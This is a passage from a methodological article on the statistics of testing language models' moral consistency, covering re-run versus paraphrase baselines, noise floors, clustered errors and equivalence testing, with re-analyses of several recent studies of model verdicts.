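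The comparison of 35 against 20 "report" verdicts is effectively a statistical metamorphic test. It checks whether the probability of a verdict stays the same, rather than whether each verdict does. In ordinary metamorphic testing, as the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, any violation of the relation counts as a failure, so a single chance flip would count against the model. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) applies a similar statistical approach to language models under another name. It presents a general test, not specific to moral verdicts, of whether an edit to the input changes a model's outputs more than sampling noise would explain.

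### Dividing a budget between pairs and repeats

A tester with a fixed number of runs can buy more pairs or more repeats of each pair. The law of total variance shows what each purchase does. With $N$ pairs and $K$ runs of each case, the variance of the estimated average shift is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\omega^2 + \frac{a + b}{K}\right]$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true shifts across pairs, and $a$ and $b$ are the averages of $p(1-p)$ and $q(1-q)$. Wang calls the first part data noise, because it depends on which questions happen to be in the test, and the second prediction noise. Repeats reduce only the prediction noise, while more pairs reduce both.

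If the total number of runs, $2NK$, is fixed, doubling $K$ halves $N$, and the variance rises or stays the same. For estimating the average shift, new pairs are therefore at least as good as repeats if they take no more resources to obtain. Miller gives an example in which two models answer 198 questions and the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is 13.2 points. Ten answers per question lower it to 7.5 points. By the same formula, using those runs for 1,980 questions with one answer each would lower it to 4.2 points.

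Good new questions often take more work than extra runs, though, and many tests have a fixed set of questions. In those cases, repeated runs can help a great deal. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models must differ by 8 points for a significant result with one answer per question, but only 2 to 4 points after averaging many answers. In most of the tests Wang examined, prediction noise was larger than data noise. On one programming test, data noise became the larger of the two when the temperature fell from 0.8 to 0.2, while total noise hardly changed. Wang compared models on questions with right answers, so the relative sizes of the two kinds of noise could be different in paired moral tests.

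Repeats matter more when the tester is looking for shifts that cancel out across pairs. Suppose the probability of "report" is 0.9 on Monday and 0.8 on Thursday in half of the pairs, and the reverse in the other half. The average shift is zero and the excess flip rate is 1 point. The table shows two ways to use 4,000 runs. The first result is the smallest average shift that the design would detect with 80% power if there were one, given the same noise. The second is the chance that a permutation test on the squared shifts gives a significant result.

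| Design | Smallest detectable average shift | Chance of detecting the canceling shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 pairs, 2 runs of each case | 3.3 points | 42% |
| 100 pairs, 20 runs of each case | 4.2 points | 99% |

In the larger set, about 96 pairs would have two verdicts of each kind. By chance alone, 32 of these would be complete reversals, and the shifts would raise that number to only 39. Running each case twenty times leaves far less noise in each pair's estimate. A compromise design, with 200 pairs and ten runs of each case, would detect an average shift of 3.7 points and find the canceling shifts 95% of the time.

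A set of 100 pairs does worse than a set of 1,000 when the shifts vary widely between pairs. If their standard deviation were 30 points, the smallest detectable average shift would be about 4 points with 1,000 pairs and 9 with 100. A small set can also miss rare shifts. If the model reverses completely on one pair in 100 and is consistent on the others, a random set of 100 pairs has a 37% chance of including no reversals.

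Many researchers run a whole test several times and report how much the overall score varies. This estimates only prediction noise, and does so imprecisely. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five runs, such an estimate had about 500 times the variance of one based on the variation within each question. A tester who already has the repeated verdicts should therefore analyze them pair by pair.

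### Pairs that are not independent

These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. But testers often write a few stories and produce many pairs from each by changing names, places or sums of money. If the model reacts to the weekday in one version of Maria's story, it will probably react to it in the others.

Miller's remedy is to calculate clustered standard errors, which treat each story as a group. If $d_i$ is the estimated shift in pair $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average over all $N$ pairs, the standard error of the average is

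$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{stories}} \Big(\sum_{i \text{ in story}} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

The formula for the clustered standard error adds the deviations of pairs from the same story before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction increase the standard error. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

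Suppose a tester makes ten pairs from each of 20 stories, and the estimated shifts of two pairs from the same story have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times as high as for independent pairs, so the 200 pairs estimate the average about as precisely as 54 independent pairs would. Repeated runs of one pair form a group in the same way, so a tester can't treat 4,000 runs as 4,000 independent observations when generalizing to new stories. Kaplan similarly criticizes a well-known misalignment test because its eight questions give it only eight independent units, however many replies it collects.

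The permutation test doesn't need this correction because it measures only whether the model's answers shift on the pairs tested. A significant result could come entirely from one story.

### When a test finds nothing

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a model is consistent. If a model gives a "report" verdict in 14 of 20 runs under one condition and 8 of 20 under another, the p-value is above 0.05, but the best estimate is a shift of 30 points. Twenty runs per condition are too few to rule out either a very large shift or almost none.

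To support a claim of consistency, the tester must decide how large a shift would still be negligible and show that the true shift is probably smaller. This is called an equivalence test. The usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the shift and check that it lies entirely within the chosen limits, such as ±5 percentage points. The interval is 90% because the method runs two one-sided tests, one against each limit, at 5% each.

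Showing that two cases are equivalent takes many runs. If the true shift in Maria's case is zero and the limits are ±5 points, an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test requires about 600 runs of each case when the verdict probability is 0.9, and about 1,700 when it is 0.5. An average over many pairs needs far fewer runs per pair, but a small average can hide large shifts that cancel, so the tester should also calculate an upper limit for the squared shift. Suppose verdict probabilities are near 0.85 and the estimated squared shift is exactly zero. A test of 100 pairs with 20 runs of each case would then rule out a typical shift of more than about 6 points. With 1,000 pairs and two runs of each case, the limit would be about 11 points.

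Kaplan's study shows how to report a finding of no change. It used 30 questions about self-interest, with six paraphrases of each, and treated the 30 questions as the independent units. Each version of a model answered the full set twice. Comparing the two sets of answers is a null test, because the true difference is zero. Across 40 versions, the 95% interval excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. A tester could do the same by running Maria's Monday case twice and treating the two runs as a pair. If more than about 5% of many such pairs differed significantly, something other than sampling noise, such as a change to the model partway through, would be affecting the verdicts.

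The null test also shows that the program that labeled the answers accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so more questions would improve precision much more than a better labeling program would.

For each comparison, Kaplan reports the smallest change the test would detect with 80% power (2.8 standard errors). For findings of no change, Kaplan also reports the 90% interval. When one model could reason before answering, training data that was 75% harmful had no detectable effect on its self-interest answers, and any change was within ±3 points. With reasoning off, training data that was 25% harmful also had no significant effect, but there was probably a real change that the test was too small to confirm. The estimate was a drop of 4.7 points, the test could reliably detect only changes of 8 points or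 more, and larger shares of harmful data produced drops of 15 to 43 points.

An equivalence result also applies only to the settings tested. The model that stayed within ±3 points after training on 75% harmful data gave acceptable answers 30 points less often when Kaplan turned its reasoning off.

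## Is re-running the same prompt a sufficient baseline?

Re-running both prompts can show that a model answers "report" more often when the theft happens on Monday than when it happens on Thursday. But it can't show whether the model is reacting to the weekday itself or only to the change in wording.

Some recent audits of medical AI use re-runs as their baseline. *Instability Floors* (2026) measures how often an AI agent changes its action when the prompt stays the same, and compares this with the flip rate when the patient's demographic details change. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, report a re-run flip rate of 8.7% for one agent and point out that a flip rate below this can't be attributed to the demographic change. Even a higher flip rate could come from either the patient's identity or the new wording.

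### Every edit changes the wording

Yang and colleagues take their argument from causal inference. A treatment has a single well-defined effect only if it doesn't matter which version someone gets. Changing a patient's gender in a text can be done in many ways. A tester can change "he" to "she" throughout or edit one line that states the gender, and a model may react differently to the two edits. Each edit therefore changes the wording as well as the intended feature.

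Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, measured how much inconsistency re-runs miss. They asked eight models at temperature zero whether they agreed with 40 statements of social stereotypes. The models failed to give the same answer to three identical requests in 6.3% of cases, and to three equivalent wordings in 10.5%. The second figure also includes sampling noise, so wording added about four percentage points.

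Changing the form of a question can affect a model's answers far more than re-running the same prompt. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models about 20 moral dilemmas, sometimes asking whether they approved of an action and sometimes whether they opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off tended to answer "no" to both, so its rate of endorsing the same action differed by 91 percentage points between the two questions. Re-running either question alone would have given a consistent but misleading answer.

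Other tests found that wording had little effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts that asked models to choose whom or what to protect, and found no reliable shift in any of four models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models rate job applications on a five-point scale. Two rewordings of the instructions changed the rating gap between Black and White applicants by 0.02 points or less, with intervals that excluded changes larger than 0.08. A tester therefore can't assume a standard allowance for wording and has to measure it for the models and cases being tested.

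### A paraphrase of the same size

Yang and colleagues propose editing each case a second time without changing its meaning, then checking whether the intended edit changes the model's answer more than this paraphrase does. The paraphrase should change the same share of tokens as the intended edit. Replacing "Monday" with "Thursday" in Maria's case changes one word, so a matching paraphrase might replace "till" with "register". In one of their own examples, a patient writes that her arms hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase changes a "somewhat intense" ache to a "fairly intense" one.

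GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases, with up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target amount of change. If every attempt missed, the paraphrase used was generally the closest one that changed too little.

An edit should be compared with paraphrases that change a similar amount of text, because larger paraphrases cause more flips. When Yang and colleagues asked a small Llama model whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, while those that changed 60% flipped 14%. An edit's effect can therefore look too large or too small if the paraphrases change much less or much more of the text than the edit does. For instance, rewriting the patients' messages in colorful language caused 26 percentage points more flips than adding a fixed, irrelevant sentence, but only 17 points more than matched paraphrases.

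Even 17 may be slightly too high. The paraphrases matched 98% of the gender edits, but only 43 of the 196 edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens. For the other 153, the paraphrases changed too few tokens, which makes the baseline too easy to exceed.

A tester who compares flip rates needs re-runs as well as paraphrases. Let the probability of "report" be $p$ for Monday, $q$ for Thursday and $r$ for the paraphrased Monday case. The flip rate for the weekday minus the flip rate for the paraphrase is then, on average,

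$$(q - r)(1 - 2p)$$

With $p = r = 0.6$ and $q = 0.9$, the weekday flip rate minus the paraphrase flip rate is −6 points, although the weekday affects the model's answers and the paraphrase doesn't. First subtracting the average re-run disagreement of the two prompts being compared from each flip rate leaves the squared shifts, $(p-q)^2 = 0.09$ for the weekday and $(p-r)^2 = 0$ for the paraphrase, which correctly show an effect only for the weekday. Yang and colleagues largely avoid the problem by also comparing token probabilities directly.

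### How many effects survive the comparison?

For the smaller of two models, gender swaps flipped 14.9% of answers to the medical exam questions and paraphrases flipped 14.1%, a difference well within chance. For the larger model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0% (p = 0.04), so gender probably did have a small effect of its own.

Yang and colleagues then revisited a published study of medical triage, which had reported that models react to patients' gender and writing style. The study has 100 cases, each with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. Four edits swapped the gender, removed it, added uncertain language or added colorful language. Yang and colleagues compared each edit with matched paraphrases on each question, using two models and five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing,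 all for colorful language on the smaller model. Because the five measures overlap heavily, the result is easier to interpret as significant changes in 2 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model.

They also compared the same 24 combinations with re-runs, using ten runs of each prompt. Fourteen exceeded sampling noise, including two of the six gender swaps. Of those 14, 12 failed the comparison with paraphrases, so a tester who relied on re-runs would have reported seven times as many effects as one who used paraphrases.

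Some of those 12 may still be real effects of the intended feature. The paraphrase comparison is harder to pass because an edit has to change the model's output *more* than a paraphrase does, whereas the re-run comparison requires only that the edit change it at all. The two tests also used different measures, and Yang and colleagues do not estimate how much each difference contributed. With only 100 cases, a moderate effect could easily miss the corrected threshold.

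Their last re-analysis used DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people on which an earlier study had found that Claude 2.0 discriminated. They compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 profiles that differed in gender, race or age. On the larger Llama model, changing the race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.0 on average, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. Yet none of the 14 contrasts exceeded the paraphrase baseline on either model.

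Few tests of moral verdicts report both how often paraphrasing a case changes the verdict and how often altering its demographic details does. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* reports both, but with only ten cases of each. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 changed its verdict in one of ten paraphrase pairs and in two of ten sets of three demographic versions. These figures can't show whether demographics mattered more than wording, because three versions have more chances than two to produce different verdicts, and one case shifts a rate by ten percentage points.

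### Can the method find a real effect?

A baseline that filters out nearly everything might be too strict. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for the other, far more often than under paraphrases. As a negative control, they made the patient a year older and asked the same question. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046).

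The positive control shows only that the method can detect a very large effect. Vohra and Ravikiran ran a more informative check by planting disparities of known size in their data. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, but their estimate for a disparity of 0.10 was too imprecise to exclude zero. A tester could do the same by planting shifts of 5 or 10 points.

The occupational bias is the best evidence that the paraphrase method finds subtler effects. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen models 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Because the models were nearly certain about most biographies, gender swaps flipped the answer less than one percentage point more often than paraphrases did. The bias was clear only when the researchers tested whether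 the changes went in a consistent direction.

The DiscrimEval tests ignored direction, which weakens the result of 0 out of 14. Suppose that changing a person's race always pushes a model toward "yes", while paraphrases push it just as far but equally often toward "no". A comparison of sizes would find no difference between them, although only the change of race has a consistent effect. The same could happen in Maria's case, as these invented probabilities of "report" show:

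| Wording | Monday | Thursday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reworded | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The weekday and the rewording each move the probability by 0.3, so the weekday's effect doesn't exceed the paraphrase baseline. But in both wordings, the model is less likely to recommend reporting the Thursday theft. To find such an effect, the tester should reword *both* cases several times and check whether the gap stays in the same direction. If the weekday had no consistent effect and the gap were equally likely to go in either direction for each wording, a test with ten wordings would show the same direction in all of them only about once in 500 tests.

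It also helps to vary how the text expresses the feature, since "Thursday" may have associations that remain however the rest of the story is worded. The tester could give a date instead. Young and Matthews did something similar by stating the patient's race and sex in some prompts and suggesting them only through a name in others. They used two names per group to distinguish the effect of a particular name from an effect of race. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction.

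### A precise answer to one wording

Many runs of one prompt can be misleading, as a test using the trolley problem shows. In this problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. For *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time, compared with 99.2% for o1-mini, which reasons before answering. The gap is far too large to be sampling noise. Pfeffer and colleagues described it as part of a utilitarian turn, a shift toward judging actions by the total harm they cause, but acknowledged that they hadn't varied the prompt.

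In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with the same version of GPT-4o and got "yes" in 30.3% of 1,000 runs. The figure stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the session, and its 95% interval is about 27% to 33%. But when the prompt described the dilemma instead of naming it, the answer was yes in all 100 runs. When the question was whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible", the answer was yes in 99 of 100. GPT-4o mini doesn't reason before answering either, yet 99% of its answers were yes even with the original wording, so reasoning doesn't explain the original gap.

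Refusals and evasions can't fully explain GPT-4o's low figure, though Himmelreich attributes it to them. They made up 49% of the model's replies to the original prompt, but when the question was "Should you pull the lever?", it gave a clear answer in 97 of 100 runs, and 59 of those answers were "no".

Some of the variation could reflect real differences in what the prompts asked, because the wordings are not all paraphrases. An action can be permissible without being what someone should do, and the version that described the dilemma also dropped a request to state the number of deaths. Even so, the 30.3% figure is a precise measurement of GPT-4o's response to one prompt but a poor guide to how utilitarian the model is.

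Part of the original claim held up. Given a full description of the footbridge version, where saving the five means pushing someone off a bridge, the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 said yes 71% and 43% of the time. The two models without reasoning never did. But asking whether the push was permissible raised GPT-4o mini's figure to 92%, well above both reasoning models.

Re-runs also measured noise only within one session. Nine days later, Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the original trolley prompt another 100 times, and the share of "yes" answers had fallen to 14%. A drop this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

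### When a paraphrase changes the verdict

One objection to the paraphrase baseline is that a paraphrase can change the meaning. If a tester rewords Maria's case so that the colleague "stole" the money instead of "took" it, the story sounds worse, and a model may have good reason to answer differently. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a medical case is certain to preserve its meaning. Changes of meaning inflate the baseline and make the test conservative, because the intended feature then needs a larger effect to reach significance. This makes a significant result more convincing, but the test may miss a real effect.

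Careful checking reduces the problem. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* had two judges check each paraphrase and discarded it if either found a change in meaning or in the task's constraints. The researchers also inspected 50 paraphrases themselves and found no changes in meaning. They discarded doubtful paraphrases before seeing the tested models' answers, which prevents a tester from keeping only the paraphrases that give convenient results.

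A deeper objection is that a model whose verdict changes under a harmless paraphrase has already failed to judge like cases alike. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) treats giving the same answer to paraphrases as a basic requirement, and Bonagiri and colleagues base their measure of moral consistency on the same requirement. On this view, the 14.1% of medical answers that changed under paraphrase reveal a second fault in the model, and subtracting them from the 14.9% makes the model look better than it is.

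The objection is right that subtracting the paraphrase flip rate can hide inconsistency. Suppose one model flips on 5% of weekday pairs and 1% of paraphrases, while another flips on 20% and 19%. The second model has the smaller excess, 1 point against 4, but its advice is much less consistent. A tester should therefore publish the paraphrase flip rate alongside the excess. Comparing two paraphrases of one story is also a paired moral test, with wording as the irrelevant feature, and the right baseline for that test is re-running the same prompt.

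The objection doesn't support the claim that the model treats the weekday as morally relevant, though. If changing "till" to "register" shifts the verdict as much as changing the day does, and neither shifts it in a consistent direction, the model is sensitive to wording in general. Telling it to ignore weekdays would probably not fix that problem.

Re-runs are the right baseline for testing whether a difference is random, but testing whether it comes from a particular feature requires paraphrases. A tester could get both baselines from one design by writing Maria's story in five wordings, making a Monday and a Thursday version of each, and running all ten prompts four times in random order. The 40 replies would show how much the verdict varies between runs of one prompt, between wordings of one day's story, and between the two days. Repeating this for many stories would make all three estimates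 precise enough to use.

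## How much of the reported moral inconsistency is noise?

Few published moral tests include both re-runs and matched paraphrases, so readers usually have to estimate the noise from whatever the researchers did repeat. Among four studies from 2026, noise explains almost none of the change in one and a large part of the smallest effects in another. The other two ran each case only once, so the question remains mostly unanswered.

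### Small edits to everyday dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a language model write eleven edited versions of each of their 2,939 Reddit dilemmas. Three made small surface edits, such as changing the weather. Two rewrote the story from a stated point of view, and six added a persuasive line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Four other models then judged each original three times and each edited version once, at a temperature of 0.4.

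The table shows how often the verdict on the edited version differed from the most common verdict on the original.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Printed noise floor | Matching floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
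| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% |

The printed floor is too high for these flips because it counts any disagreement among three runs. With two possible verdicts, the matching floor is the printed one multiplied by $(1+4s)/3$, where $s = p(1-p)$. This factor is between one third and two thirds. The last column applies this correction, which is not in the paper.

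Surface flips exceed the matching noise floor for GPT-4.1, Claude and Qwen. DeepSeek's surface flip rate of 8.2% falls within its noise range, so its result is unclear. Across all four models, noise would account for 37% to 74% of the surface flips.

The correction assumes that runs are independent, that the edited versions are no noisier than the originals, and that each model gives at most two different verdicts on a dilemma. The last assumption is close to true, even though the study allowed five verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva dropped 40 dilemmas because a model had given three different verdicts in three runs, so at most 160 of the roughly 980 cases in which the three runs disagreed were three-way splits.

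Their other noise measurement suggests somewhat more noise. They ran 200 dilemmas 15 times each and calculated the entropy of the verdicts, divided by the maximum possible for five verdicts. The average was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude, 0.093 for Qwen and 0.157 for DeepSeek. In the worst case, where all of that entropy came from evenly split dilemmas, the noise floors would be 5.0%, 6.4%, 10.8% and 18.2%, in the same order. GPT-4.1's rate of surface flips is still well above its floor and Claude's is slightly above, but Qwen's is not. The evidence that small edits change verdicts more often than noise does is therefore strong for GPT-4.1, fair for Claude and weak for Qwen.

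Even the flips that remain after accounting for sampling noise may be reactions to wording. Changing a trivial detail flipped 6.9% of verdicts, removing a sentence flipped 7.9%, and adding an irrelevant one flipped 8.1%. Without a comparison to paraphrases that change the text by as much, we can't tell whether details such as the weather or the time of day had any effect of their own.

### Which dilemmas do the real flips come from?

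Van Nuenen and Sachdeva argue that edits tip ambiguous cases, citing the correlation between a dilemma's entropy and its flip rate. They calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1, so that one unusual run couldn't inflate both measures. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, although the abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71.

Comparing their fitted flip rates with the expected noise suggests something different. At a normalized entropy of 0.4, a model that wavers between two verdicts is split about 65 to 35, and two runs of the unedited dilemma would differ about 45% of the time. The fitted flip rate there is 35% to 55%, so noise could explain all of it. At an entropy of 0.05, two runs would differ less than 5% of the time, but the fitted flip rate is 15% to 25%. Most of the flips that noise can't explain are therefore in dilemmas where the model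 had seemed almost certain. (These rates pool all eleven edits, and the point-of-view rewrites probably contribute a large share.)

Sauter and Schirmer found a similar pattern in a test that included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. On unedited dilemmas, both models rarely chose an action with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, yet the action they favored often changed when the researchers added details about emotions or consequences. Each probability came from 60 runs, so noise can explain little of this change. However, some of the added details may be morally relevant, so some of the changes may not be inconsistent.

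DeepSeek was decisive in that test but was the noisiest of the four models on the Reddit dilemmas. A noise floor depends on both the model and the set of cases, so a tester can't reuse one from another study.

The same problem arises within a study. Edits changed 54.0% of models' original verdicts that no one was at fault, compared with 8.9% of those that blamed the other person. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva don't report a separate noise floor for each verdict. "No one at fault" is probably common in ambiguous dilemmas, where re-runs would also differ often, so subtracting the overall floor of 8.3% from 54.0% would overstate the effect of the edits.

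### Point of view and persuasion

The flip rate for point-of-view rewrites, 24.3%, is far above any plausible noise floor. Subtracting even the highest matching floor for each model leaves at least 14 percentage points. The cause of these remaining flips is harder to determine.

The models received different instructions for the original and rewritten posts. They judged the originals using the forum's own labels, such as "YTA" for "You're the Asshole", and the rewrites using labels such as "At_Fault" or "Main_At_Fault". The original posts were already in the first person, so the "first-person" rewrite kept the narrator's viewpoint and mainly removed the forum's language. It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrite, so most of the effect appeared without any change from "I" to "they".

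Changing the instructions alone can have an effect of this size. On 100 unedited dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, or asked for the explanation before the verdict. Between any two of these formats, 22.5% to 28.0% of verdicts differed. They chose the dilemmas to include equal numbers of four verdicts, which probably made the sample more ambiguous than the full set and raised its noise floor above 8.3%. But GPT-4.1, which rarely changed its verdict between runs, changed 39% of its verdicts when they moved the instructions. The 24.3% is mostly real inconsistency, but it may come from how the tester asks for a verdict rather than from who tells the story.

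Using the matching floor matters more for persuasion. DeepSeek's flip rate of 10.6% would look like noise against its printed floor of 13.4%, but it is above the highest matching floor, 8.9%. The direction of the flips is better evidence. With lines meant to make the narrator look guilty, 1,931 flips went toward blaming the narrator and 601 went the other way. With lines meant to make the narrator look innocent, the counts were 1,404 and 938.

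Both sets lean toward blame, but noise alone can produce lopsided counts, because a single run differs from the majority of three more often in the direction away from the majority. But this bias is the same for both sets of lines because they share the same originals. The net counts, 1,330 and 466, differ by 864 flips out of about 35,000 verdicts in each set, or 2.5 percentage points, which is far more than chance would produce.

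So the persuasive lines have a systematic effect, but that effect isn't necessarily an inconsistency. A line like "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator, and a careful human judge might also take it into account.

### When the result is an average of many runs

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, reported much larger effects relative to noise. They asked five families of models which of two groups to save from death, for example five young people or six old ones. They then added a short cue favoring one group, such as "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the group's name, and in a separate condition they added the same cue favoring the other group.

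The cues changed the share of choices for a group by 15.0 percentage points on average. The change was 17.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias, and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral choices. To measure noise, Blandfort and colleagues re-ran the prompts without cues, and the share changed by an average of 1.1 points in the first test and 1.7 on BBQ. For DailyDilemmas, they used an earlier noise measurement of about 2.5 points.

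These floors are so low partly because each share is an average. In the test of whom to save, each share averages 800 replies at a temperature of 1, from eight runs of each of 100 combinations of group sizes. If a model picked the first group with probability 0.8 every time, two single replies would differ 32% of the time, but two averages of 800 replies would typically differ by only about 1.6 percentage points.

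If a cue lowered that probability to 0.65, the average would fall by 15 points, about nine times the noise. A tester who ran each case once would see a flip rate of 41% against an average re-run disagreement of 39%. The same model and the same shift therefore give very different ratios in the two tests, so comparing Blandfort and colleagues' ratio of 15.0 to 1.1 with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's ratio of 7.5 to 8.3 would be a poor way to judge which models are more consistent.

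Huang's study of yes-no bias shows the same contrast in real data. When Huang sent identical prompts to a model called Luna three to fourteen days apart, 14.4% of the answers changed, but the model's average over 18 items moved by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval of about ±0.025. Question form shifted its verdicts by 0.26 to 0.31, so noise explains almost none of that effect. Two Claude models were steadier, changing 2.5% of their answers after four weeks and 1.2% after two.

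Blandfort and colleagues' noise check is incomplete because they re-ran only the versions of the models without reasoning, and only on prompts without cues. In the test of whom to save, the large samples make up for most of this. If replies are independent, two averages of 800 replies each differ by at most about 2 points on average, whatever the model's probabilities are. Noise could approach 15 points only if it affected whole batches of replies together, for instance because a provider had updated the model. The largest change in any single re-run was 5.2 points, on BBQ.

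They also checked whether the result depended on the wording of the cue by rewording the user's stated preference for the young or the old in ten ways. Without a cue, GPT-5.2 chose the young 57% of the time. Stating a preference for the young raised that to between 79% and 94%, depending on the wording. Stating a preference for the old also raised it, to between 63% and 78%, so that cue backfired in every wording. The size of an effect varied more with the wording than its direction did. Llama 3.3 70B chose the young 26.6% of the time after the original cue for the old, and 0.1% of the time when the cue was in the passive voice. The check covered only four models, one type of cue and one pair of groups.

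Close to the full 15 points remain here, and much of that looks like moral inconsistency because, on most moral views, the user's personal preference should not decide who lives. One of the seven cues is harder to interpret because it gave three examples in which the chosen group was always the smaller one. Models that reasoned before answering often treated these examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task, which is a sensible way to read a puzzle. But the effect doesn't depend on that cue. With only the one-sentence cues in the user's message, the average shifts were 13.0, 19.3 and 15.4 points.

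### One answer to each query

Nokhiz and colleagues found contradiction rates of up to 78%, but they ran each of their 36 prompts only once, so they have no estimate of how much contradiction sampling noise alone would produce. The prompts cover four scenarios and three schools of ethics, with three versions of each question.

The 78% is also the highest of twelve averages. It comes from a single scenario, in which someone lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death, with questions framed in terms of duty. Three responses from each of three models, compared within each model, give nine pairs, and seven of them conflicted. Across the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs (18%) conflicted. Even if the nine pairs were independent, a 95% interval for the 78% would run from 45% to 94%. They are not independent, because each response appears in two pairs.

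If three responses each give a yes-or-no verdict, either all three agree or one differs from the other two, so there must be zero or two conflicting pairs. Of the twelve combinations of model, scenario and school that had any conflict, six had one conflicting pair and one had three. In at least those seven combinations, the comparison was measuring something other than a flip between yes and no.

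In one example, Nokhiz and colleagues counted two of Llama's responses about the mother as inconsistent, though many readers would see two versions of the same opinion. The first response concluded that the morality of the choice depends on motivations and consequences. The second concluded that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her from harm. Both were sympathetic to the lie, and neither gave a firm verdict. The researchers translated the responses into formal logic and counted them as inconsistent because the first describes what the answer depends on, while the second states an obligation to weigh things up.

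The three versions of a question were not paraphrases either. One was about lying to the mother and included the objection that this violates a duty to tell the truth. Another was about telling her the truth and included the objection that this puts a rule above the duty to protect her. A model that goes along with whatever the question suggests would contradict itself across these versions, which would be a real fault. Re-runs would help separate that fault from noise. Running each of the 36 prompts ten times on each model would take 1,080 responses, a small number for models of this size, and would show how often two answers to the same prompt conflict.

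### One run at temperature zero

In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) tested whether models judge a dilemma differently in English and Chinese. Nine models judged 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese test. Each model judged each dilemma in four conditions, with the story in either language and instructions to reason in either language. When both the story and reasoning languages changed from English to Chinese, 20.2% of verdicts changed on average, ranging from 15.9% for GLM-4.6 to 31.8% for Ernie 4.5.

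Li and colleagues ran each condition once at temperature zero and state that random variation between runs therefore doesn't apply. But Suzuki's measurements of medical labels showed that commercial services can give different labels from run to run at that setting. The nine models also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so small differences have more chances to change it.

The paper gives confidence intervals for the flip rates and concludes that the differences between models are not sampling noise. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random set of dilemmas from the test and recalculates the flip rate. This shows how much the result depends on which dilemmas are in the test. The bootstrap reuses the recorded verdicts, so it can't show how much they would change in another run.

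Suppose a model ignores language completely and gives its preferred verdict with probability 0.886 on every dilemma. Its expected flip rate would be 20.2%, and with 1,895 dilemmas the 95% interval would be about 3.6 points wide. Li and colleagues report the same average flip rate and average interval width. A narrow interval is therefore not evidence against noise, and one model may flip more often than another only because it is noisier.

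The results for Nemotron Nano 9B closely resemble those of the invented model. On the Reddit dilemmas, its verdict changed in 22.9% of cases when only the story's language changed, 23.0% when only the reasoning language changed, and 22.6% when both did. Li and colleagues interpret such overlaps as dilemmas vulnerable to both changes, and calculate a "shared fragility" of 80% for this model. But if all the verdict changes were noise, the three rates would be equal and the same formula would give about 77%.

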